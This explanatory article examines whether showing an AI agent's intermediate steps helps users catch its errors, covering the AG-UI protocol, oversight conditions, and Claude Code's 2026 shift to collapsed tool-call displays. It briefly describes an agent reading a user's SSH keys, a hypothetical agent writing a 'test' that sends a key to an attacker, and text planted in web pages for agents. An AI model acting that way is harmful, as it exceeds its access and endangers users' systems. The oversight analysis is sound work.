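# Streaming an AI agent's intermediate steps to its user: does it help oversight?

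## What a running agent shows its user, and what oversight requires

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools, such as a web browser, a file system or an email account. A run is one execution of a task, from the request to the final result. Some runs end within a minute and others take hours. Many agent products show the user the steps the agent plans to take, the tools it uses and short messages about its progress during the run. Engineers call this streaming because the messages arrive one by one as the agent works. Developers offer it as a convenience and as a form of oversight, a way for people to monitor software that acts on their behalf. Researchers have only recently begun to test whether people who see the steps catch the agent's mistakes.

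### One run on the screen

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) set a task for people using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system whose agent works in a web browser. The task was to find how much a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets if they went four times in a year. The arithmetic is easy, but finding the prices is tedious, which is why someone might hand the task to an agent.

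The user first sees a plan, which for the aquarium might be to find the daily ticket prices, find the pass prices, multiply and compare. Then the agent starts making tool calls, which are requests to a program, such as to open a page or click a button. Each call is shown with its inputs and result. Magentic-UI describes every action in text, shows the browser live in a second panel, saves screenshots at intervals and offers a summary for each group of actions. The run ends with a final answer. Some products also show a summary of the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before its answer or next action, in place of the trace itself.

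The event stream is the sequence of messages that the agent's software sends to the user's screen. A front-end protocol gives the stream a shared format so that any agent can work with any user interface. One such protocol is AG-UI, whose *Events* documentation defines separate messages for events such as the start of a run, a piece of text or a tool call. The trace is the record of steps, actions, explanations and screenshots that the user can read, and it can hold much less than the stream.

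In several of the aquarium runs, the agent did not find the youth price and used an estimate. It also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, and it had to choose one ticket price although the aquarium's prices vary by day. The total it gives as its final answer still looks normal.

### When the user can step in

| Form of oversight | When it happens | What the user can still change |
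|---|---|---|
| Plan review | Before the first step | The whole approach, or whether to start |
| Permission prompt | Just before one action | Whether that action goes ahead |
| Live monitoring | During the run | Every step the agent has not yet taken |
| Post-run review | After the result | What to do with the result, and any action that is reversible |

During plan review, the parents could insist that the agent use only the aquarium's own website. They could not object to the estimated youth price, because the agent makes that estimate only later, after failing to find the real price. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Plan Mode in which the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent carries it out. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that Plan Mode exists because users sometimes tune out repeated requests for approval when a task takes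 dozens of actions.

Those requests are permission prompts, and they suit actions such as paying for the passes, whereas looking up a price would seldom trigger one. The number of prompts a user sees now depends heavily on settings. According to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, users of Cowork, its agent for office work, can approve actions by hand, let an automated check review most of them, or skip approvals almost entirely, but permanently deleting files requires explicit permission. Older descriptions of Claude Code as asking before every change are out of date for most subscribers, because Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced the switch to automated checks on most plans in August 2026.

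Live monitoring is the form of oversight that streaming supports most directly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex* describes an agent whose users can review progress, answer questions and change direction while it works. Parents who were watching when the agent gave up on the youth price could type in the correct figure. Reviewing the run afterward would work equally well for them, provided they did it before buying anything, but it would not help someone whose agent had already sent an email.

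### Five conditions and their product

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Successful monitoring requires that information about the problem is available and that the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Successful intervention requires an overseer who is able to act and an action that is feasible. For a streaming display, it is useful to split availability in two, because a message can be in the event stream but never reach the screen, and to combine the two requirements for intervention, which gives five conditions in total.

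1. **The error leaves a sign in the stream.** An estimated price may appear as an estimate or merely as a number. An option that the agent never looked up may leave nothing at all. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) deals with consequential choices of this sort, which agents make without bringing them to the user's attention, including assumptions that fill gaps in the request and departures from the user's instructions.

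2. **The interface shows the sign.** Designers choose a granularity, meaning how finely the display divides the agent's work, from every call down to one summary line. A line that reads "found ticket prices" hides the estimate even when the full record contains it.

3. **The user looks.** Existing oversight tools generally assume someone with the time and motivation for a deliberate inspection, as *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) points out, whereas a person waiting for an agent is often idle for a short and unpredictable spell. Those who do keep watching are subject to the vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare signals over time.

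4. **The user recognises the error.** A parent who does not know that the aquarium has a youth price will read straight past a wrong one. Asking for reasons may not help: *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that it can be impossible in practice to find out why an agent chose a tool or modified its plan.

5. **The user stops or corrects the agent in time.** For the savings figure, any moment before the purchase will do. For a file deletion, the user may have seconds. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, count it as a mistake to treat an available takeover button as proof of effective control. People who have been watching automation instead of doing the task also tend to intervene more slowly or less well, a problem known as out-of-the-loop performance.

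This list doesn't include motivation as a separate item, though motivation affects whether an overseer looks and whether they stop the agent. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adopts an earlier set of four requirements for an effective overseer, in which motivation is more prominent: causal power, epistemic access (knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions.

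Suppose that an error has occurred, and give each condition a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones hold. The chance that the display prevents harm is then the product:

P(harm prevented | error) = P(sign) × P(shown | sign) × P(looks | shown) × P(recognises | looks) × P(stops in time | recognises)

This is the chain rule of probability. The conditions don't have to be independent, as long as each factor is conditional on everything before it.

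The product can be small even when no factor is below one half. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of errors leave a sign and the interface shows 70% of those signs. The user looks at half of the signs shown, recognises half of those, and acts in time on 80% of the ones they recognise. The display then prevents harm from about one error in eight (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.126).

If the designer shows every sign, 0.7 becomes 1 and, with nothing else changed, the product rises to 0.18. But a fuller display is also longer. If the extra length cuts the chance that the user looks at the relevant line from 0.5 to 0.35, the product falls back to its original 0.126. Much of the disagreement about streaming is about how much the extra length reduces that chance.

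The product covers only one way to prevent the error. A permission prompt or a check after the run gives the user another chance to catch it, but the chances aren't independent, since a parent who has never heard of the youth price will probably miss the error both times.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

A suspicious user catches errors but also stops work that was fine. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, therefore analyse the overseer's job with signal detection theory, which deals with telling signals from noise. Flagging the agent's work when it is wrong is a hit, while accepting it is a miss and shows overreliance. Flagging correct work is a false alarm, and accepting it is a correct rejection.

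The hit rate is the share of wrong results that the user flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that the user flags. Neither means much alone, since someone who rejects everything has a hit rate of 100%. Imagine 100 runs, of which 20 contain an error. Anna flags 10 of the 20 bad runs and 8 of the 80 good ones, so her rates are 50% and 10%. Ben flags 14 bad runs and 18 good ones, for rates of 70% and 22.5%. Ben catches more errors, but is he better at spotting them? The standard measure of sensitivity is

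d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It comes to 1.28 for both. Ben is simply quicker to object. A new display that turned every Anna into a Ben would look like a success to anyone who counted only the errors caught. It might even be one, if errors cost far more than interruptions, but it would not have made the errors any easier to see.

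Experiments that give people a trace and ask them to check it will usually overstate how often the same people would catch problems when they are doing something else while the agent runs. People who are asked to check a trace will almost certainly look at it, so the hit rate measures how well they recognize a problem once they are looking.

Trust, confidence and satisfaction are easier to measure than error detection, and questionnaires about agents often include them, but they don't show whether users catch errors. A user can trust an agent and miss its errors, or like a progress display only because it makes waiting less boring. With the last interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, participants reported more confidence in their decisions, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Asking people whether they were paying attention is not much more reliable. In interviews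 for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), twelve everyday users of AI could describe lapses in their oversight but often had not noticed them at the time.

### The case for showing the steps

The most obvious benefit of streaming an agent's steps is that users can correct errors early. By the time an agent delivers finished work, it has already made all the underlying decisions. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) argues that people need to be able to find errors before they propagate. For example, one wrong price in a spreadsheet affects every formula that refers to it.

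Steering matters even when the agent has done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, from August 2025, describes a hypothetical agent that is told to reduce customer churn and starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts. The user might not see the connection until the agent explains that customers whose sales reps sit in a noisy open-plan area leave more often. With that explanation on screen, the user can check the data or redirect the agent.

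Watching may also teach people what an agent can and cannot do. The best evidence is usage data in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). New users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions behind them. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, and the most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. But an interruption does not always mean the user caught an error. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and the figures do not measure how many errors passed without an interruption.

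A trace also helps with accountability, because it lets the user, an employer or an investigator reconstruct what happened. A log of tool calls is better for this than the agent's description of its own work. Zhu and Cai reasonably want success and side effects to be checkable against evidence from outside the model's own account.

### The case against relying on them

Critics point out that users have to oversee an agent while pursuing a goal of their own. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists the tasks that oversight adds: granting permissions, judging whether each choice is accurate and each step is safe, and foreseeing consequences. Developers accept part of this criticism. Anthropic concedes that too much detail can overwhelm people and describes its own display as a middle ground that needs more work.

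False assurance is a more serious objection to streaming steps than overload, because overloaded users at least know they haven't checked the agent's work. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues conclude that the usual practice of describing and summarising an agent's steps creates "an illusion of accountability". A record detailed enough to expose the agent's errors is too long to read, but shortening it can remove them. A sensible-looking list of steps also gives people a reason to believe the answer.

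The last objection concerns blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that poor oversight arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. Product documentation already shows signs of this. OpenAI told users in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that "you're always in control", but warned them on the product's help page, *ChatGPT agent*, that safeguards do not remove every risk and that it "remains important to monitor" the agent. Anthropic invites Cowork users to describe an outcome, step away and come back to finished work, but further down the same page advises them to "stay close" when money, messages or important files are involved. Both pieces of advice are sensible, but nobody can follow them at once. Passi and Singh observe in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that agents also move fast and can act on many systems together, so a small mistake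 can cascade through a workflow. If the steps were on screen while that happened, the user may find it hard to argue afterwards that they had no warning.

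## The AG-UI event stream and what it leaves out

AG-UI is an open protocol, so anyone can check what it allows an agent's software to send to the screen. CopilotKit, a company that makes interface components for agents, announced the first stable specification in 2026 in *Introducing AG-UI 1.0*. Version 1.0 is still current. AG-UI's *Key Changes* lists two small additions in the working draft of version 1.1. One is relevant to oversight because it lets the agent's software mark a tool call as failed while the run is still going.

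The protocol sorts its events into eight families: runs and steps, text, tool calls, reasoning, state, activity, sub-agents, and anything else the developer wants to add. According to AG-UI's *Event Streams*, an agent's software has to send only the events that open and close the run.

### One run, event by event

Suppose the parents from the aquarium example give their task to an agent that uses AG-UI. A simplified stream might look like this, with invented prices:

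```
RUN_STARTED          runId: r1
STEP_STARTED         stepName: "find ticket prices"
TOOL_CALL_START      toolCallId: c1, toolCallName: "read_page"
TOOL_CALL_ARGS       toolCallId: c1, delta: {"page": "aquarium tickets"}
TOOL_CALL_END        toolCallId: c1
TOOL_CALL_RESULT     toolCallId: c1, content: "Adult $40. Under 4 free."
STEP_FINISHED        stepName: "find ticket prices"
STATE_SNAPSHOT       snapshot: {"adult": 40, "youth": null}
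STATE_DELTA          delta: replace "youth" with 30
ACTIVITY_SNAPSHOT    content: {"ticket prices": "done", "passes": "done"}
REASONING_MESSAGE    "Comparing four visits with annual passes..."
TEXT_MESSAGE         "Annual passes would save your family $140."
RUN_FINISHED         outcome: success
```

The listing leaves out a second tool call, which returns the passes' total cost, $300. It also shortens each piece of reasoning and text to one line. In a real stream, each piece has an opening event, one or more fragments and a closing event.

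RUN_STARTED gives the run an identifier and can repeat the request, which helps a viewer who did not write it. STEP_STARTED names a phase of the work. AG-UI defines a step as a label over part of the stream, and the event that ends the step carries little besides that label. A tick beside "find ticket prices" therefore means that the program reached the end of that phase, whether the agent found every price or only one.

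The tool call begins with the tool's name, and its arguments follow in fragments as the model generates them. According to AG-UI's *Tool Calls* page, the interface must not act on them before TOOL_CALL_END. This is sensible, since a truncated path to a folder of duplicate photos may be the path to all the photos. TOOL_CALL_END means the arguments are complete, but they may still be invalid, because the protocol carries them as plain text and leaves the checking to the application. The result, if the stream includes it, then arrives in one piece. When the user's own application runs the tool, for example to let the user pick a file, the result goes back to the agent at the start of the next run and never appears in the stream.

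State is a value that the agent and the application keep in sync, such as a plan, a form or a document. A snapshot replaces the whole value and a delta changes part of it. In the example, the snapshot has an empty slot for the youth price, and the error happens when the delta fills it with 30. A parent who compared the delta with the tool result a few lines above could see that the 30 did not come from the page. But the format has no standard way to mark a number as an estimate, so the developer would have had to add a field for it.

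Activity events carry progress updates for display, such as a checklist that fills in. AG-UI requires the interface to remove them from whatever it sends back to the agent, so the agent does not resume its work from the checklist.

A RUN_FINISHED event can indicate that the run succeeded, that it paused for input or that someone cancelled it. If the outcome is missing, the run counts as a success. Older interfaces discard outcomes they don't recognise, so they would also show any outcome added in a later version as a success. The designers included the cancelled outcome in version 1.0 for this reason. A RUN_ERROR can also follow RUN_FINISHED if a failure is discovered late. These outcomes describe only how the program ended, so a run can be marked as a success even if its figure for the savings is wrong.

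### What the software records and what the model writes

Some events are by-products of the agent's work, such as the tool names, arguments and results that the software around the model passes on. Other events contain the model's own account of what it is doing.

| On the screen | Where the content comes from | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | The model writes them and the software passes them to the tool | What the agent asked for |
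| Tool result | The tool, or the website behind it | What came back |
| Start and end of runs and steps | The developer's code | How far the program got |
| State and activity | The developer's code or the model | Depends on the application |
| Plan, explanation, reasoning, answer | The model | What the model wrote about its work |

The model generates a tool call's arguments, and applications using AG-UI are supposed to treat them as untrusted input. They are still good evidence of what the agent did, because they are the instruction itself, not a description of it. If the model writes that it will look up the youth price but then requests the page on group bookings, the arguments show which page it requested.

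A tool result is better evidence about the prices, because the model did not write it. The parents can compare the final answer with the text of the ticket page and notice that the page gave no youth price. An explanation offers no such comparison. A model that has misread a page will usually repeat the misreading when it explains what it found, and the explanation will fit the answer perfectly. (Whether reasoning text reflects how the model reached its answer at all is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

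An event's name does not always show where its content came from. Microsoft's *State Management* documentation includes sample code that takes the model's reply, tries to parse it as structured data and sends the result to the screen as a STATE_SNAPSHOT. A user who sees a panel of prices may think they came from a database when the model generated all of them. The code then runs the model again to write a friendly summary, with the first reply as part of its input, so the summary will probably match the panel even if the prices are wrong.

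Recorded results can also be factually wrong. A mail program may return "sent" after handing the message to a server that later rejects it. A web page may be out of date or show the price for a different day. It may also contain text that an attacker planted for the agent to read, which is why AG-UI forbids applications from treating a result's text as an instruction from the user.

In version 1.0, the result event has no field for failure, so the agent's software can flag the failed call only by sending a MESSAGES_SNAPSHOT, an event that restates the conversation. This usually comes after the run, which the *Tool Calls* page describes as "too late for anything the user watched happen". The developer can describe the failure in the result's text, but the interface can't reliably use that text to decide when to turn the line red. The 1.1 draft adds an optional error field for this purpose,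 but a missing error does not prove that the call worked, because older software cannot send one.

Some interfaces handle only text, so they also drop the non-text parts of a result, such as images. If a tool returned "done" with a screenshot of an error page, such an interface would show only "done". The specification recommends a warning when this happens but does not require one.

The record can also change later, because AG-UI's MESSAGES_SNAPSHOT event replaces the interface's copy of each message it contains and removes most messages it omits. Developers need this to make corrections and restore lost connections. But unless the application kept the original events, someone who reviews the conversation after a run may read something different from what a colleague watched live.

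### What a valid stream can lack

The simplest omission is an event the developer never chose to send. A valid stream can consist of only "run started", a paragraph of text and "run finished". The parents would then see the $140 but nothing about the ticket page. They also couldn't tell this run from one where the agent opened no pages and made up all the prices, because both produce the same stream.

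Sometimes events are missing because the format used to send them can't carry them. Shortly before version 1.0, AG-UI's *Subagents* page reported that the protocol's compact binary format could carry 19 of the 36 event types then defined, which excluded tool results, reasoning and activity. Version 1.0 generates its binary format from the same schema as the rest of the protocol, which should close this gap for updated software.

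Work is harder to follow when the main agent delegates it to other agents, called sub-agents. Version 1.0 has events that mark when a sub-agent starts and stops, and a tag that identifies which sub-agent produced each event, but both are optional. The *Subagents* page explains that integrations with agent frameworks left them off by default because the start and stop events would break older interfaces. Without the tags, the output of three sub-agents looks like "one undifferentiated wall of text". If one was looking for ticket prices, another for pass prices and the third for discounts, the parents could not tell from a line such as "price not found, using an estimate" which price was missing.

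Updates may also stop while a sub-agent works. The integration for LangGraph, a framework for building agents, sends no state during that time because a snapshot would be incomplete. This is a good reason, but a user watching the panel can't tell why it has stopped updating.

Developers can withhold reasoning too. AG-UI's *Reasoning* guide sets out three choices:

- With full visibility, the stream carries the complete reasoning trace as readable text.
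- With summary only, the user gets a condensed version and the detail travels in encrypted form.
- With hidden reasoning, everything is encrypted and the user sees no reasoning text.

The interface stores the encrypted text and returns it to the agent later so the model can pick up where it left off, but neither the interface nor the user can read it. In one of the guide's examples, the user sees the line "Processing your request securely..." while the detailed reasoning passes through encrypted. In another, the encrypted part records why the agent called a particular tool, which an overseer would want to know.

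There are legitimate reasons for this. Some model providers keep the full reasoning private, and reasoning about a medical file may contain details that should not be stored in plain text on every laptop. But the guide goes too far in recommending the events that mark the start and end of reasoning as an audit trail "without content exposure". These events can show that the model reasoned and, if they carry timestamps, for how long, but they can't show an auditor why the agent deleted a file.

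AG-UI has no event type for options the agent never considered or sources it never opened. If the agent in the aquarium runs never considered whether the family lived in Washington State, the stream contains no event about it. A parent who reads every line would notice the gap only if they already knew that residence matters. A developer could tell the model to list its assumptions and send the list as a custom event. That would probably help with assumptions the model is aware of making, but the list would again be the model's own account, and the most damaging omissions may not appear on it either.

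Finally, the stream does not contain the true state of the outside system. AG-UI's state events describe a value that the agent and the application share, and AG-UI warns applications to validate it before acting on it. If an agent books aquarium tickets and then sets "booked" to true, that value comes from the agent's side. Confirming the booking requires a separate query to the aquarium's system after the agent has finished. An application can make that query and display the answer, but a developer has to build the check because AG-UI doesn't include one.

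### How much other protocols expose

AG-UI is one of several protocols that carry messages during a run. The Agent Client Protocol connects coding agents to code editors, while A2A (Agent2Agent) lets one agent hand a task to another. MCP (Model Context Protocol) connects AI applications to outside tools and data, and a tool server can send progress notifications during a long request.

| Protocol | What it connects | What can arrive during the work |
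|---|---|---|
| AG-UI | An agent and a user interface | Text, reasoning, tool calls and results, state, activity |
| Agent Client Protocol | A coding agent and an editor | Text, reasoning, a plan, tool calls with their status and output |
| A2A | One agent and another | Changes in the task's status, messages, pieces of the output |
| MCP progress notifications | An application and a tool server | A rising number for one request, sometimes a total and a short message |

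The Agent Client Protocol comes closest to AG-UI in what a user could see. Its tool calls have a status that can be "failed", so an editor can show a failure as it happens. Its tool-call updates can also include the changes to a file, which are more useful for a programmer to check than a description of them.

A2A deliberately exposes much less, because its designers wanted agents from different companies to cooperate without revealing their internal memory, methods or tools. A user whose agent delegates a purchase this way may see only that the task is "working" and, later, a receipt. Ghumare, in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*, dates the final version 1.0 to March 2026 and cautions that almost all the field-level details in the 2025 guides are now wrong.

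MCP's progress notifications carry the least information of the four. In the 2025 versions of the specification, a notification contains a token that identifies the request, a number that must increase each time, and optionally a total and a message. Servers don't have to send any. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the July 2026 version as a break with the earlier standard, particularly for large deployments. A progress bar built on these notifications shows the server's reported progress on one request, but not whether the request was sensible.

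One product may use several of these protocols at once. An agent might report to the screen through AG-UI while it delegates research through A2A to a second agent, which calls a tool through MCP. However detailed the AG-UI format is, it cannot restore what the other protocols left out. The parents would see a full record of the first agent's actions, including when it passed the question on, and then an answer, but not how the second agent reached it.

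### The interface makes the final selection

Everything so far concerns the first of the five conditions, whether the error leaves a sign in the stream. The second is whether the interface shows that sign, and AG-UI leaves this almost entirely to the application. An interface has to accept events from every family, but it can ignore those it doesn't need, and it can hide reasoning entirely. According to the *Tool Calls* page, applications typically show a card with the tool's name and arguments, but the protocol does not mandate any particular form of interaction.

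Three interfaces could therefore receive the aquarium stream and all comply with the protocol:

- One prints each tool call with its result and each change of state. Its user can see the page without a youth price, followed by a youth price of $30.
- Another shows the name of the step with a tick beside it.
- The last shows a spinning icon until the answer arrives.

The same sign of the error was available to all three, and only the first gave the parents a chance to find it.

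Defaults matter because many developers will keep them. In CopilotKit's standard chat component, reasoning text appears live under a "Thinking…" label and then collapses to "Thought for X seconds", with an arrow to open it again. Users who come back after the run therefore have to click to see the text. In 2026, Claude Code's developers similarly collapsed tool calls by default.

The specification does contain a few rules about honesty toward the user. An interface must not present a cancelled run as a success or a failure, or a failed run as a success. Applications should ask for consent before executing a tool call with side effects, and they must never present a call as approved by the user when it was not. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce such obligations in the messages themselves.

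AG-UI does not require an interface to show tool results, and it is hard to see how it could. The same protocol serves a chat window that draws charts and a console that changes a company's servers, and the two need different displays. Developers who adopt AG-UI get a common way to send evidence to the screen, but they still have to decide which evidence a busy user should see.

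## Claude Code's switch to collapsed tool-call displays in 2026

Until January 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code printed a line in the terminal for every file the agent read. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) describes a typical case in which the user could see that the agent had read `package.json`, `tsconfig.json` and `README.md`, and how many lines of each. Version 2.1.20, released on 27 January, replaced these details with a count, such as "Read 3 files". It also replaced the agent's search terms with a count, such as "Searched for 1 pattern". Users who wanted the file names now had to press a key or change a setting.

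Claude Code still recorded the names. The change affected whether the interface showed the sign of an error, not whether the sign existed.

Anthropic hardly announced the switch. The 2.1.20 entry in its *Changelog* (2026) mentions "collapsed read/search groups" only to explain that their verbs would change from present to past tense once the work finished. Even a careful reader of the release notes would not have learned that the display no longer showed file names.

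### An agent that reads the wrong configuration file

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix payment timeouts on a company's live website. The live site takes its settings from `config/production.yaml`, which allows three seconds for a payment. The agent instead opens `config/staging.yaml`, the settings file for the company's test site. It finds a limit of 30 seconds, concludes that the limit is fine and rewrites the code that retries failed payments.

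With the full list on screen, the programmer would see something like this:

```
Searched for "timeout"
Read package.json (42 lines)
Read src/payments.ts (210 lines)
Read config/staging.yaml (35 lines)
Read src/retry.ts (88 lines)
```

The same work could also appear as a count or as a summary of its purpose.

| Display | What appears | Lines | Does it reveal the wrong file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list | The search and each file name | 5 | Yes, to someone who knows which file the live site uses |
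| Count | "Searched for 1 pattern", "Read 4 files" | 2 | No |
| Summary by purpose | "Checked the payment time limits and the retry code" | 1 | No, and it suggests that the agent checked the right limit |

If the agent had misunderstood the request and started on the layout of the payment page, a summary by purpose would probably reveal that faster than a list of files. In this example, the summary misses the mistake because the agent understood the purpose but opened the wrong file. The count misses it too, since it would be the same if the agent had opened the correct file. Reviewing the finished code would not help much either, because the agent edited only the retry code, so the configuration file does not appear in the changes.

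The full list takes longer to read, and the extra time grows with the length of the run. If an agent does 60 such groups of searches and reads in an afternoon, the list takes up 300 lines, the counts 120 and the summaries 60. On a screen that holds 50 lines, the list fills six screens, the counts about two and a half, and the summaries just over one.

A compromise is to put the file names on the same line as the count. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, an unofficial patch for Claude Code, does this. According to its documentation, Claude Code already had the names and discarded them when the line collapsed. But the patch names every file only if there are three or fewer. If there are more, it prints the last name and the number of others, so this programmer would see `src/retry.ts` and "+ 3 more", with the wrong file among the three not named.

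### The developers' objections

The dispute reached a wide audience on 11 February, when WXLCKNO (2026) submitted *Claude Code Is Being Dumbed Down*, a blog post by a writer using the name Yoshi, to the programmers' forum Hacker News. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, replied there as bcherny, and developers made most of their objections in the same thread.

The most persuasive account came from a chief technology officer who works across a large shared codebase. Files that contain the word "payment" can belong to different parts of a business, and this user saw an agent pick the wrong part at least once a day. The officer would watch for about three seconds at the start, check that the agent was looking in the right place, and then turn to another task. This kind of live monitoring takes very little effort, but the user has to see a handful of file names before the agent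 builds anything on the wrong ones. A display that named the files at the start of a task and collapsed them later would have suited this user.

Others objected to the cost. An agent that starts from the wrong files wastes tokens, the units of text that providers use to measure a model's usage. One developer reported saving thousands of tokens by interrupting the agent and supplying the missing context. Another complained of having to wait for the final list of code changes, when the agent had already spent $5 to $10 on the task.

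The security objection is less clear-cut. A user had noticed Claude Code reading a file of SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and had emailed Anthropic about it in January. The user said they would have missed the extent of the problem if the file name had not been on screen. A critic replied that nobody should rely on spotting one message in a large amount of output. An agent could also write a "test" that reads the key and sends it to an attacker, which the list of files read would not reveal. The critic is right about prevention, which requires keeping the keys out of the agent's reach. But the display let the user find the problem without looking for it, and a detailed log can't do that if people open it only when they already suspect something.

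One developer complained about the effect on auditing. Their scripts saved the output of Claude Code's verbose mode as a log, and when Anthropic changed what that mode printed, they would have to rebuild the log from another source.

The chief technology officer of an accessibility company, who uses a screen reader, said the change left a choice between "no information" and "all information". A screen reader speaks text aloud in order, so its user cannot glance at a line and skip the next twenty. The old display had offered a middle option by showing the file names and little else.

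### Cherny's reply

Cherny argued that Claude Code's display had to change because the agent could now work unattended for much longer. At launch, its model could run for less than 30 seconds before going wrong. By February 2026 it often ran for minutes or hours, and sometimes for days. Printing every call from such a run fills the terminal and makes it hard to find the file edits and tool calls that matter to the user. Terminals also have little space and only one font size, and some draw text slowly. Cherny's solution was progressive disclosure, in which the display shows the most relevant information first and the detail on request.

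Several commenters rejected the point about slow terminals, saying that terminals had handled far more text than this for decades, and blamed the way Claude Code draws its screen. Cherny said that the team had recently rewritten that part of the program and could now show more. The argument about attention is much stronger, because few people will read 300 lines of file names to find one that looks odd, however fast the lines appear.

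It also fits what Anthropic's staff say about their own habits. In a July 2026 conversation with the programmer Simon Willison, Claude Code's head of product, Cat Wu, recalled monitoring everything the first version tried to do, often refusing its requests and asking whether it had checked a particular file. If the agent now finds the right file far more often, each line of the list is less likely to be worth reading.

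But this argument supports showing fewer details, and it does not justify showing the number of files read. A commenter asked Cherny when that number would ever help a user notice that the agent was on the wrong track. It can help in extreme cases. An agent that answers a question about a program without reading any files has probably guessed, and one that reads 400 files to correct a spelling mistake is on the wrong track. Between those extremes, the number is almost useless. In response to a similar question, Cherny said that the team did not want to hide everything, and that it might hide more as models improve.

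The weakness of the count also undermines progressive disclosure, because showing detail on request works when the visible line gives people a reason to ask for it. "Read 4 files" gives them no reason, since it looks the same whether the agent read the right files or the wrong ones. The programmer in the example would have to open the details every time.

Neither side had measured how many errors users catch with each display. Cherny cited more than a month of use inside Anthropic, which produced "an experience that most users preferred", but people may prefer a display with less detail and still miss more errors with it. The developers had better anecdotes, but could report only the errors they had caught. They had no record of the wrong files they scrolled past under the old display, or of the times they interrupted an agent that was doing fine. Users who were satisfied with the count also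 had less reason to join the argument. Settling the question would require planting wrong files in some runs, assigning users to a display at random, and comparing both hit rates and false-alarm rates. Microsoft's studies of error finding in Magentic-UI traces, covered in a later section, are closer to such a test than anything either side cited.

### What Anthropic restored and what it collapsed next

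Cherny conceded that the design had "missed the mark" for some users, and Anthropic changed it several times. The main concession was to repurpose verbose mode, which had previously printed nearly everything. In a January note, *26 01 10 verbose mode* (2026), one user recommended it for seeing all of the model's thinking and noticing when a run is going wrong. By version 2.1.39, in February, verbose mode instead showed file names and search patterns, and users had to press Ctrl+O to see the fuller record.

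The revised verbose mode gave the critics most of what they wanted, but they associated the name with something else. Many kept saying they did not want verbose mode. Cherny kept explaining that it now did what they asked, and eventually agreed that the team should probably have renamed it. People who had liked the old verbose mode lost its continuous display and had to open the new one.

The later release notes show Anthropic adding detail in some places and removing it in others:

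| Date in 2026 | Version | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 2.1.45 | The current file or search pattern appears under the count while the agent works |
| 20 March | 2.1.81 | Reads and searches through MCP collapse into "Queried" and the server's name |
| 25 March | 2.1.83 | Users can search the full transcript |
| 1 April | 2.1.89 | Interactive sessions no longer generate thinking summaries by default |
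| 8 April | 2.1.97 | An optional focus view shows the request, one line about tools and the final response |

The February change helps someone watching at the right moment. In the example, `config/staging.yaml` would appear under the count and disappear when the agent moved on. A user who returned a minute later would see only "Read 4 files".

The MCP change extended the same treatment to outside tools and data. If an agent looks up a customer in a company database, the user may see which server it queried but not which customer it looked up. Anthropic treats outgoing actions differently. In April it gave messages sent through Slack, an office chat service, a compact line that names the channel. The focus view also shows how many lines each edit changed. The displays seem to give changes more space than reads. That is sensible on a small screen, but the payment fix went wrong because the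 agent read the wrong file, and in the SSH keys example the problem was the reading itself.

Focus view hides the most, showing the user only the agent's final message. Because of this, Anthropic adjusted the agent to write more self-contained summaries there two days after introducing the view. Someone who chooses it depends heavily on the model's own account of the run.

Anthropic has also made some information more visible. Since March, Claude Code has always shown a notice when it switches to a different model. Previously, the notice appeared only in verbose mode.

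The spring defaults appear to still be in place. Anthropic's release notes for 30 October to 10 November 2026 list no reversal of the collapsed display or the change to thinking summaries. *UI & Display*, an unofficial guide to the settings, lists thinking summaries as off unless the user turns them on. So by default, a user sees counts of files and searches, plus the name of the current one while the agent works, and can open a fuller transcript with Ctrl+O. According to Anthropic's settings page, typing `/config verbose=true` turns on verbose mode.

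### Cursor and agents that search the web

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, produced a display similar to the one Anthropic had designed in its version 2.3, perhaps by accident. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a user reported that the filename appeared while the agent was reading a file and then disappeared, leaving only the word "Read". Cursor's support staff treated this as a fault. They suspected an MCP server making many calls and asked the user to switch it off and try again. A commenter in the Claude Code dispute preferred Cursor for its visibility, despite finding it slow.

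For an agent that researches on the web, the equivalent of a file name is a search query or page address. A user of OpenCode, another programming agent, described watching models go to the wrong site for documentation and interrupting them to supply the right one. The user wrote that a line such as "Accessed 6 websites" would justify a flood of complaints. Magentic-UI, the system from the aquarium example, avoids the problem by showing the browser itself, but this makes the trace very long.

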